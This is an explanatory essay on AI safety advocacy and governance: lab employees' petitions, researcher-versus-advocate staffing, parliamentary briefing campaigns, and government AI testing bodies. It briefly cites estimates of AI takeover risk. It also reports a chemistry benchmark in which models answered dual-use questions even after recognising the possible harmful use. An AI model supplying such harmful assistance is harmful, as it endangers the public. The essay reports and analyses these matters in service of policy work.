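On July 28, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement doesn't call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). A copy of the signatures saved that day lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By early August the total was 1,324, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

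The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the text, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names.

The staff addressed Washington because no lab can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the need to slow AI. The companies' endorsements publicized the idea but committed neither company to slowing down, since the statement's only request is for the means to do so.

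Google DeepMind employees petitioned against a contract term that barred them from criticising the company, even after they left. Google said it had no plans to enforce the term against former staff and began leaving it out of new contracts, but it didn't amend the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relays November reporting from *The Washington Post*. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, with helping to force the change. This matters for policy because former staff can tell legislators things that current staff can't, though people who signed the old contracts still have only Google's assurance that it doesn't plan to enforce the term.

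More than 580 Google employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse a classified AI deal with the Pentagon. Over 100 DeepMind employees separately demanded that the company keep their research and models out of weapons development and autonomous targeting. The Next Web reported that Google signed the deal anyway.

DeepMind staff in Britain then sought recognition for two unions in May, which would create the first union at a frontier AI lab, according to Nolan (2026), *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. They asked Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, and to restore an abandoned promise not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools. They also wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google refused recognition but offered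 talks, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

The level of support is uncertain. Organisers said that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind had voted in favour, but Google replied that there had been no company-wide vote (JBizNews, *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*). The talks did not satisfy the staff, and on November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) put the number of eligible employees at roughly 1,000. By December 1 organisers expected a vote soon, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number at 1,200.

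So far, Google has dropped a clause it said it wouldn't enforce but kept a contract it wanted. Staff seem to win more easily when the company gives up little by agreeing. A recognised union could change this because management would have to negotiate with it, though winning a ballot wouldn't by itself end any military contract.

Individual protest can attract far more attention. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety and called on other staff to rethink their work, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). His post drew more than 115 million views within days. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his equity vested, which made him more credible, but many colleagues might not be willing to do the same. Bores told Gioino that 16 members of Congress had contacted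 him in the week after the resignation. However, Coxon can resign only once, and he no longer has a vote in anything Anthropic's staff decide together.

AI researchers' bargaining power may not last. The Pacing the Frontier statement warns that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, researchers will be easier to replace, and their threats to walk out will carry less weight. Staff who want formal rights inside these companies therefore have a reason to seek them soon.

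### What technologists give up

Ana, the engineer in the earlier example, would give up 12 testing tools to spend a year on policy. Steinhardt's main objection is this loss of technical work, and it is strongest against a permanent career change. Testifying at a hearing might take a few days, and signing a statement takes minutes. But the quickest forms of participation may be the least useful, since Felten's two-way conversation depends on relationships that take years to build.

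The loss also looks smaller for the profession as a whole. TechCongress placed 15 people this year, which barely reduces the number of engineers available to build tools but could noticeably increase the technical knowledge in 15 congressional offices. This suggests that a shortage of toolmakers isn't a good reason to discourage engineers from policy work, except perhaps those with a tool that nobody else could build.

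Technical knowledge also goes out of date, especially in AI. A couple of years away could seriously handicap someone who designs tests of frontier models, but it would matter less to someone drafting whistleblower protections. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy doesn't have to move as fast as technology, because it deals with technology's effects on people, and established laws against deception and discrimination already cover many of those effects. Short placements also help. The Royal Society has sent researchers into government departments for three to nine months, which gives them time to learn how officials work and still return to their old jobs. Returning is only attractive, though, if universities and companies value the time away.

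The objection that technologists lack political skill is harder to dismiss. A good engineer may not know when to offer an amendment, whom it will offend or which objections are really about something else, and officials who defer to engineers on technical matters may also defer to them on politics. Khan argues that inexperience can be an advantage because newcomers bring creativity and an entrepreneurial attitude, but she recruits newcomers and so has reason to reassure them. Her better answer is that people can learn political skills on the job, in what she calls "a master's in Congress".

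Technologists can also draw on other people's skills and support. Bores had the backing of 55 organisations for the RAISE Act. After letters from hundreds of colleagues failed to stop the Pentagon deal, the DeepMind staff turned to two unions whose officials negotiate with employers for a living.

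## The case for more advocates

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued that the field had far too few advocates for its number of researchers. He is a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risks, made a broader case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Both want some researchers to change jobs and the rest to spend more time talking to officials.

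Both also stood to gain from this advice. Segerie tells readers to discount his view accordingly, and Green-Lowe began making his argument in an appeal for donations to keep CAIP open.

### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe looked up the staff of relevant organisations on their websites and LinkedIn. He counted titles such as "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research, and titles such as "government relations associate" and "communications director" as advocacy. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did, and counted anyone who seemed to work on AI only part of the time as half a person. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

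Green-Lowe left out government employees, most professors, people doing technical safety research, and anyone who seemed to oppose all AI regulation, including many company lobbyists. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff, who he expected would soon need other jobs, and the 22 people at Epoch AI, whose work he saw mainly as forecasting. Counting CAIP's ten as advocates would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1. Counting Epoch's 22 as researchers instead would raise it to 4.0. The count is hard to check, because Green-Lowe calls some of his classifications snap judgements and offered the list only to people with a good reason to see it. Still, the errors would have to be large for advocates to be the majority.

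Some researchers also brief officials. To account for this, Green-Lowe assumes that all researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. This lowers the ratio to just under three to one.

Green-Lowe thinks having more researchers than advocates is a mistake, though this isn't obvious. He reasons that support staff are only as useful as the number of people they support. One surveyor can help a thousand builders, but a crew of two builders would do better with a third builder than with a surveyor. He places governments closest to the goal of changing AI companies' incentives, with advocates one step away, people who draft bills two, commentary on proposals three and general theory four. A theoretical paper changes nothing until other people have turned it into a proposal, drafted a bill, taken it to legislators and got it passed.

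He also found that many congressional offices had gaps in their knowledge that could be filled without new research. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, a district office director asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

### An illustrative model

Green-Lowe gives his reasoning in words. The model below is only an illustration of it, and its main input is invented. Suppose an advocate working alone produces one unit of influence, and each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction *k*. With *A* advocates and *R* researchers, the total is:

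Output = *A*(1 + *kR*)

If *k* is 1%, 202.5 researchers make each advocate about three times as effective as one with no research to draw on. For a fixed total of *N* people, output is highest with *N*/2 + 1/(2*k*) advocates. The second term is always positive, so at least half the people should be advocates. If *k* is below 1/*N*, they all should be.

Suppose a researcher starts spending a few hours a week on advocacy. The existing advocates lose a little support, but the field gains a part-time advocate. By Green-Lowe's figures, the switch is a net gain if the researcher is more than *k* × 55.75 / (1 + *k* × 202.5) times as effective as an existing advocate. That threshold never exceeds about 27.5%, however large *k* is.

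| Boost from each researcher (*k*) | Best split of 258 people | Gain in output over the actual split | How effective the first researcher to switch must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 229 advocates, 29 researchers | 134% | 14% |
| 1% | 179 advocates, 79 researchers | 90% | 18% |
| 5% | 139 advocates, 119 researchers | 56% | 25% |

The gains assume that everyone who switches becomes as good as the existing advocates, which is optimistic. The last column, which doesn't rely on that assumption, suggests that even a mediocre advocate would be worth more than one more researcher.

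However, the result assumes that research is useful only for helping these particular advocates. Some researchers reach officials directly, like the academics whose report Governor Newsom requested. With *k* at 1%, a typical advocate produces about three units of influence. A researcher who gets 2.5 units by talking to officials herself should stay in research unless she would be a better advocate than the existing ones.

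Research can also serve any number of people at once. If it helps about 250 others, who might be agency staff, journalists or campaigners in other countries, as much as it helps advocates, and their work matters as much, the same researcher should again stay in research. Many of the measurement tools that Jacob Steinhardt wants built would have users like these, so the staffing argument is a much weaker objection to building them than to writing a theoretical paper that nobody outside the field will read.

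Advocacy can also backfire. Suppose a newcomer is usually half as effective as a veteran but has a 20% chance of doing as much harm as a veteran does good. Her expected contribution is 20% of a veteran's, barely above the 18% she needs. If the chance of harm is 30%, her expected contribution drops to 5% and she should stay in research.

Officials' time may be the tightest limit on advocacy. Green-Lowe estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If advocates compete for that time, doubling their number won't double their influence. A former CAIP employee replies that people make more time once a subject interests them, citing Representative Bill Foster, who visited a CAIP demonstration and later attended other AI safety events.

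None of these complications undermines Green-Lowe's most modest proposal, which is that anyone who has spent four weeks writing a policy paper should spend eight more hours getting it to someone with the power to act on it.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

Segerie argues that governments and companies already know of useful safety measures and aren't applying them. He says, for example, that companies selling synthetic DNA still have no legal duty to screen orders for dangerous sequences. SaferAI, a rating organisation, gave Anthropic the highest score for risk management, which was only 35%. A company that copied the best practice in the industry would have scored 59%.

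He describes political will as a pipeline through which individual policymakers move:

- **Level 0:** They know that serious people see a big problem.
- **Level 1:** They are convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.
- **Level 2:** They actively push for measures to prevent it.
- **Level 3:** They keep pushing when it costs them something or leaves them isolated.

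Only Level 3 fully meets the usual definition of political will, the readiness to act even when it requires some sacrifice. Segerie estimates that roughly three members of Congress are at that level, and that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums haven't reached Level 0. About 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or the danger of losing control of it, and that number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. If the trend continued, all 535 members would have done so in less than two years, which makes the lack of awareness seem temporary. But Segerie doubts that political will can grow fast enough without more advocacy.

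He and his colleagues searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words to show how rarely anyone names the largest risks. "Cyber" appeared in 518 submissions, "superintelligence" in 15, and "takeover" in one. But a submission can describe a takeover without using the word. A reader had an AI model check every submission for the idea and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar.

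Segerie added the 7% to his essay but kept his claim that under 1% of submissions discuss existential risk. He had reread 64 submissions about AI pursuing its own goals and found that around nine mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. The reader's 7% seems more relevant to policy, because a government can want to keep AI under human control without expecting extinction. Neither figure measures what officials believe, since most submissions came from organisations that chose to write in.

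Polls partly support both Segerie and Steinhardt, who argues in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* that the appetite to regulate already exists. Segerie cites a YouGov series in which the share of people expecting AI to harm society rose from 34% to 47% in six months. But when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% mentioned AI. A legislator can agree with voters that AI needs rules but still put her effort into another issue, such as housing.

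Steinhardt and Segerie also have different rules in mind. Segerie wants an international agreement strong enough to slow AI development, but a politician may dislike chatbots that flatter children without believing in the dangers that worry Segerie. Steinhardt's and Segerie's proposals overlap on independent audits, where Segerie seems closer to the truth, since Illinois has required them without waiting for the cheap confidential auditing Steinhardt hopes for.

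Segerie's estimate of the value of political will comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would fall from 45% under roughly today's conditions to 7% under a well-enforced international agreement. He later raised the 7% figure to 19%. Even if he is right, his estimate covers the value of political will once it exists, not how much of it another advocate would create. Segerie's own evidence on advocates' influence is discouraging, since he cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, and that funders should stop treating this repetition as waste.

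Segerie also concedes that one AI model, Anthropic's Mythos, may have done more to alert politicians to cyber risks than every civil society group combined. This suggests that advocates could wait for events to persuade people. He answers that the officials he met after Mythos either considered only cyber risks or asked him whether it was all hype. He thinks people will recognise a warning only if advocates have explained the danger beforehand.

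Segerie suggests that technical researchers join an advocacy group and work alongside someone who knows the institutions, or submit evidence to the next public consultation. Those who prefer to stay technical can build demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, which he uses in his own presentations, or a shared library of safety techniques that smaller companies could adopt cheaply. The last suggestion resembles Steinhardt's programme. Segerie would like the field to have at least one advocate per researcher, and perhaps three.

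### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began working there. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes more than 150 meetings she held between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. They explained the risks and asked each parliamentarian to sign a public statement. The statement cites experts' warnings about extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

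Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters started introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange.

By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures, 93 from members of the Westminster Parliament and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares this with eight other British campaigns. The table shows ControlAI and the three campaigns easiest to compare with it. The monthly rates are simple averages.

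| Campaign | Support from lawmakers | Time | Per month | Staff on parliamentary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 signed the statement | 16 months | 8 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 backed the bill | 5.5 years | 4 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 signed | 12 months | 7 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 signed a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years | 10 | 10–20 |

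ControlAI recruited quickly for a small team with an unfamiliar cause. Zero Hour did about as well per member of its parliamentary staff, though it also had many volunteers. The Big Ask needed far more people and asked for less commitment, but Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The comparison is not independent of ControlAI, since both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

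The signatures are the easiest result to credit to the campaign. About half of the parliamentarians who met ControlAI and hadn't already backed the statement went on to sign it. Those who agreed to a meeting may have been more sympathetic than average, but few would have found and signed the statement on their own.

The House of Lords then held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Credit for these events is harder to assign. lgonza writes that ControlAI "spearheaded" all of them, while ControlAI describes its role in the amendment as advisory. García Martínez also credits outside causes, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

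ControlAI then drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign by July. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach. The September request is a better measure of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the earlier statement, which asked only for binding regulation.

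Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in Congress also has this aim. ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March, so the bill isn't clear evidence that such proposals would have appeared without ControlAI's work.

ControlAI mostly met people who don't run departments, which may partly explain the gap between Parliament and the government. In lgonza's comparison, British ministers had at least 530 meetings on AI with industry or its allies over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI.

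Canada provides some evidence on whether researchers make good advocates. Samuel Buteau was a senior safety scientist in the group of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, before he took charge of ControlAI's Canadian work. Writing as Ishual (2026), he reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that he has briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025, and that over 40 now publicly support ControlAI's Canadian statement. The Canadian Parliament also held a series of hearings on AI risk, which *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) attributes to this work.

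Buteau has won about as many supporters in 16 months as the British team of roughly three won per person. That is far above the 27.5% in the model. But he could use methods his British colleagues had already tested, and researchers who expect to be bad at advocacy presumably don't apply.

### The campaign for New York's RAISE Act

Advocates got New York's RAISE Act enacted, with Alex Bores sponsoring the bill in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that develops state AI safety bills, worked closely with both sponsors, and Encode campaigned for the bill alongside many other supporting organisations.

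Sneha Revanur founded Encode at 15 as a network of unpaid students. Their enthusiasm was hard to turn into results, so Encode began bringing together people who already had a stake in AI policy. They include mothers whose children died after becoming attached to AI companions, actors and singers worried about voice cloning, social conservatives, and AI safety researchers. Much of the coalition's work has been defensive. Some in Congress want to stop states from regulating AI, which could cancel the New York law. As of May 2026, the coalition had helped prevent such a ban.

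The advocates didn't have to persuade Bores, who had helped write the bill. California had also passed SB 53 about three months before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Revanur argues that governments are more comfortable following a precedent. If so, California deserves part of the credit for New York's law, though some of that credit belongs to Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

Revanur accepts that these laws have limited direct effect, since many companies already published safety plans voluntarily. She values them more for giving large states some capacity to regulate, which they could use quickly if the federal government failed to act. That capacity could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it is hard to know how much advocates have achieved until a state uses it.

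Segerie instead takes Bores and California's Scott Wiener as evidence that one legislator who cares a lot has often achieved more than broad public concern. An advocate who accepts this might do better to help such a legislator draft bills and find allies than to collect a hundred signatures.

### Could more advocacy do harm?

The policy writer Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but worries that hasty action will lock in bad rules. Segerie says he and Ball disagree mainly about the odds of an AI takeover, and that when those odds are close to 50%, doing nothing is the greater danger. Green-Lowe responds with an estimate that CAIP's proposed law would cost about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. If a law had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life were worth $1 million, its expected benefit would be $1 trillion.

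The calculation works only if the law is much more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one. A 0.1% chance of causing an equally large disaster would cancel the benefit. Green-Lowe's reason for lobbying Congress is that it rarely repeals its laws, but that is also true of bad laws. CAIP's proposed law would have created an office to update technical thresholds, and a former employee suggests adding an expiry date. Advocates who want durable laws should probably accept both measures.

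Another worry is that advocates will tie AI safety to one party and lose the other's support. Green-Lowe thinks that about four hours of training is enough to stop most people from sounding partisan, and he advises groups to hire staff and seek sponsors from both parties. García Martínez says that British lawmakers' backgrounds, such as experience in computing, affected the tone of meetings more than their party did. Segerie believes that AI policy is already partisan, although his own count of the members of Congress who have spoken about human-level AI or loss of control is nearly even, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats.

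Raising the alarm without a proposal can also make things worse. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI risk, argues that alarmed people can then end up racing to build the technology, as when people worried about AI helped to found OpenAI. Segerie replies that advocates now have plenty of specific requests, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice. García Martínez now brings up practical next steps much earlier, after a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what he could do about the problem.

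Green-Lowe thinks the field wasted its opportunity in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed but safety groups had neither a concrete policy nor a lobbying network to promote one. The lack of a policy reflected a shortage of drafting, which he classifies as support work. He would assign perhaps 10% or 20% of the field to drafting and similar tasks, so his case for more advocates still leaves room for people who can write a workable technical rule.

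### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and wrote a model law that would require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems. Green-Lowe reports that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed. CAIP was also the only listed endorser of a bill to fund better customer checks by sellers of synthetic DNA.

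By May 2025 CAIP had ten staff, a minimum budget of $1.6 million a year and about $150,000 in cash. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others had all declined Green-Lowe's requests for money. None gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some had more promising options, some no longer believed that politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from other people that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. The appeal failed and CAIP closed.

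A former employee later said that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. By this account, staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. The same person blames funders for demanding more of advocacy groups than of research groups, and estimates that advocacy gets less than 3% of AI safety funding. That estimate relies heavily on published grants, and some funders don't publish their political grants.

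Some readers suspected that funders with financial or family ties to AI companies were reluctant to support groups that put pressure on those companies. This is possible, but it seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, helped fund CAIP, and Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

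Advocates also have trouble proving they deserve the money. Green-Lowe couldn't name the three offices that accepted CAIP's edits without breaking Washington's norms of confidentiality, so donors had to take his word for what may have been CAIP's most useful work. ControlAI avoids part of this problem by asking for public signatures, which donors can count.

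## Officials who deal with AI companies, and the people who advise them

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie points out in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that powerful officials generally aren't free to add their signatures to a campaign. A campaign that counts signatures, like ControlAI's, can therefore miss the people who deal with AI companies every week. Some of them advise ministers, and others are industry-facing officials who test models or agree standards with the companies.

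People in these jobs have influence because broad instructions leave many details for them to decide. Suppose a president asks for tests of whether new models could help hackers. Someone has to decide which attacks to test, how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, and what score is worrying. That person, who may never have met a legislator, will argue over those details with the company's engineers.

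### The US centre for testing AI

The main American office of this type is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had no power to limit anyone.

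Lutnick made the centre the federal government's "primary point of contact" for industry on testing and joint research involving commercial AI. It helps companies develop voluntary standards, and it tests models for dangers it can demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American and foreign models and looks for hidden flaws in adversaries' models. Its diplomatic duty is to guard against foreign regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome and unnecessary.

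The centre's name changed again in 2026. On September 29, Donald Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By the next day, when NIST updated *Careers at CAISSI*, the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The new name doesn't limit the centre to superintelligence in the usual sense, because the order uses the term for whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word the ones Lutnick announced in 2025. Some federal agencies were still saying "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes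 confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

### How companies work with the centre

The centre's most important tool is the voluntary testing agreement. The centre signed its first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, and later renegotiated both. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can test a model before and after its public release, and developers often supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. A normal version might refuse to discuss a nerve agent, so testers would learn that the refusal works but not how much information the model could otherwise provide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing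 is presumably part of the attraction for companies, which can't easily write a good test of weapons knowledge without access to secrets.

By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, a substantial number for a small office, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. But NIST didn't say how many led a company to fix or delay a model, so the count is better evidence that the centre has access to models than that it influences what companies do with them.

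Companies can also do joint research with the centre. Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, signed a research agreement in February 2025. The first result, a chemistry test called DualChem, came out 20 months later. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry, Scale supplied much of the testing expertise, and specialists wrote 600 questions about processes that people could use for good or harm. They kept the questions private.

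Scale then ran about 30 leading models on the test. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use for a question. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find that pattern.

DualChem is close to what Jacob Steinhardt wants technologists to build, but an official chose its subject and a user was waiting for the result. Scale also has an obvious commercial interest in the arrangement. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the exercise in any other field the government cares about.

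### What the centre can and can't compel

The centre can't make a company hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. A developer that dislikes its findings can ignore them, and can presumably decline to provide the next model. Companies still have reasons to cooperate. They learn about weaknesses before their customers do, and they may hope voluntary testing will prevent mandatory testing. OpenAI had a further reason in 2025, when it asked Governor Newsom to let a federal testing agreement count as compliance with California's rules.

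In June 2026 Trump gave the most sensitive part of this work to other agencies. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency were to design a framework under which developers could share those models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. They had to consult NIST's director, among others.

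This framework is also voluntary, and under the order it cannot be read as authorizing a licence requirement or compulsory approval. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had to stop publishing its test results. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he asked them to let publication continue as far as possible, because outside researchers and businesses use the findings. If there was a halt, it wasn't total or permanent, because the centre has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. The evaluations Budd cited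 also covered Chinese models, made by DeepSeek.

The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, still hadn't published it on September 10. This secrecy could matter to the states. California may accept federal guidance in place of some duties under SB 53 only if the guidance is at least as strict, which is hard to judge without reading it.

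Other parts of the federal government can compel companies. Also in June, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in a process that the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called chaotic. So an office with no power over companies may still advise people who do have it, and the quality of its advice could matter a great deal when they are rushed.

### Britain and the European Union

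Britain's AI Security Institute works much like the US centre and tests models with their developers' consent. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published their findings. The institute isn't a regulator, and a bad result doesn't oblige a developer to do anything.

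Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents, and can examine the model itself if the documents don't settle the matter. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

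| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and corrective measures, backed by Commission fines |
| Access to models | By agreement, often before release and with fewer safeguards | By agreement, often before release | Can require access to models on the EU market |
| Staff | Six small teams, none of them hiring in September 2026 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
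| Publication | Selected assessments, with reports of a halt in June 2026 | Selected test results and research | Guidance and codes; companies' documents mostly stay confidential |

The staff figures aren't quite comparable, but they suggest that the office with the most legal power doesn't have the most technical expertise. Engineers may prefer testing new models to checking documents, and the British institute has more freedom to choose what it studies.

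Legal power doesn't guarantee early access either. Segerie says that the AI Act doesn't cover internal or military uses of AI, and that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model fell outside it because Anthropic hadn't put the model on the EU market. The US centre has no powers, yet it has tested models that nobody else outside the company could use. A voluntary agreement can give officials access to a model long before a law does, but only while the company is willing.

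The EU's powers also depend on officials being willing to use them. Segerie thinks the Act's success depends on how well the AI Office does its job, the political will of the Commission's digital department, and whether the responsible commissioner will issue fines during an international crisis. An American company facing such a fine could ask Washington for help, and the US centre's duties include resisting burdensome foreign rules.

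### Segerie's case for advising officials in private

Segerie started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal, but about 70% of the work at his think tank, CeSIA, now consists of things like private memos and letters to a single policymaker. Coming from a technical background, he at first found this kind of work "alien and slightly distasteful".

He distinguishes three ways to handle a meeting with an official. In the first, which he calls the bazooka, the visitor delivers every talking point about the danger without asking what the official needs. Many technically trained newcomers do this because they think time is short and they won't get another meeting.

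The second approach is to be a useful assistant. The visitor finds out what the official is working on this month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Help might be a short note on a puzzling question or an introduction to an expert. It might also be pointing out that the wording of a proposed measure already appears in another official document, so supporting the measure carries little political risk. When the official calls weeks or months later with a question closer to the visitor's real concern, the visitor has become a trusted adviser and can speak more frankly.

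Segerie prefers the slower approach partly because so few people in the executive branch matter for AI. He says there are perhaps three or four and they all know one another, so one bad meeting could end an advocate's access to all of them. By contrast, an advocate who annoys one of the 650 members of the House of Commons can still talk to the other 649.

He gives an example from the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme that the G7 started and the OECD runs. AI companies publicly answer the scheme's questions, and CeSIA helped to add some about protecting whistleblowers and about the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. A company can answer such questions vaguely without consequence. Still, adding them took far less effort than passing a law, and the scheme applies to companies in several countries.

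### Where the executive matters more

Segerie thinks the value of briefing legislators depends on the country. In Britain, the prime minister comes from Parliament and backbench pressure can force ministers to act, so he considers ControlAI's briefings sensible there. In France, the president appoints a prime minister who often isn't a member of parliament, and the EU has already passed the main AI law, so he would rather brief the two or three officials who matter than try to persuade a whole parliament. But with three times the staff, he would assign about a third of them to work with legislators, who can ask questions in committee and give officials political cover.

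He also prefers the executive for international work, since there is no world parliament and bodies such as the G7 consist mostly of governments. He has no experience in the United States, but says that finding one capable legislator, such as Scott Wiener, seems to have worked well there. This suggests that advocates should look for the few people who are able and inclined to act, whichever branch they work in. SB 53 needed people in both branches, since Wiener wrote it and the governor's staff helped settle its final terms.

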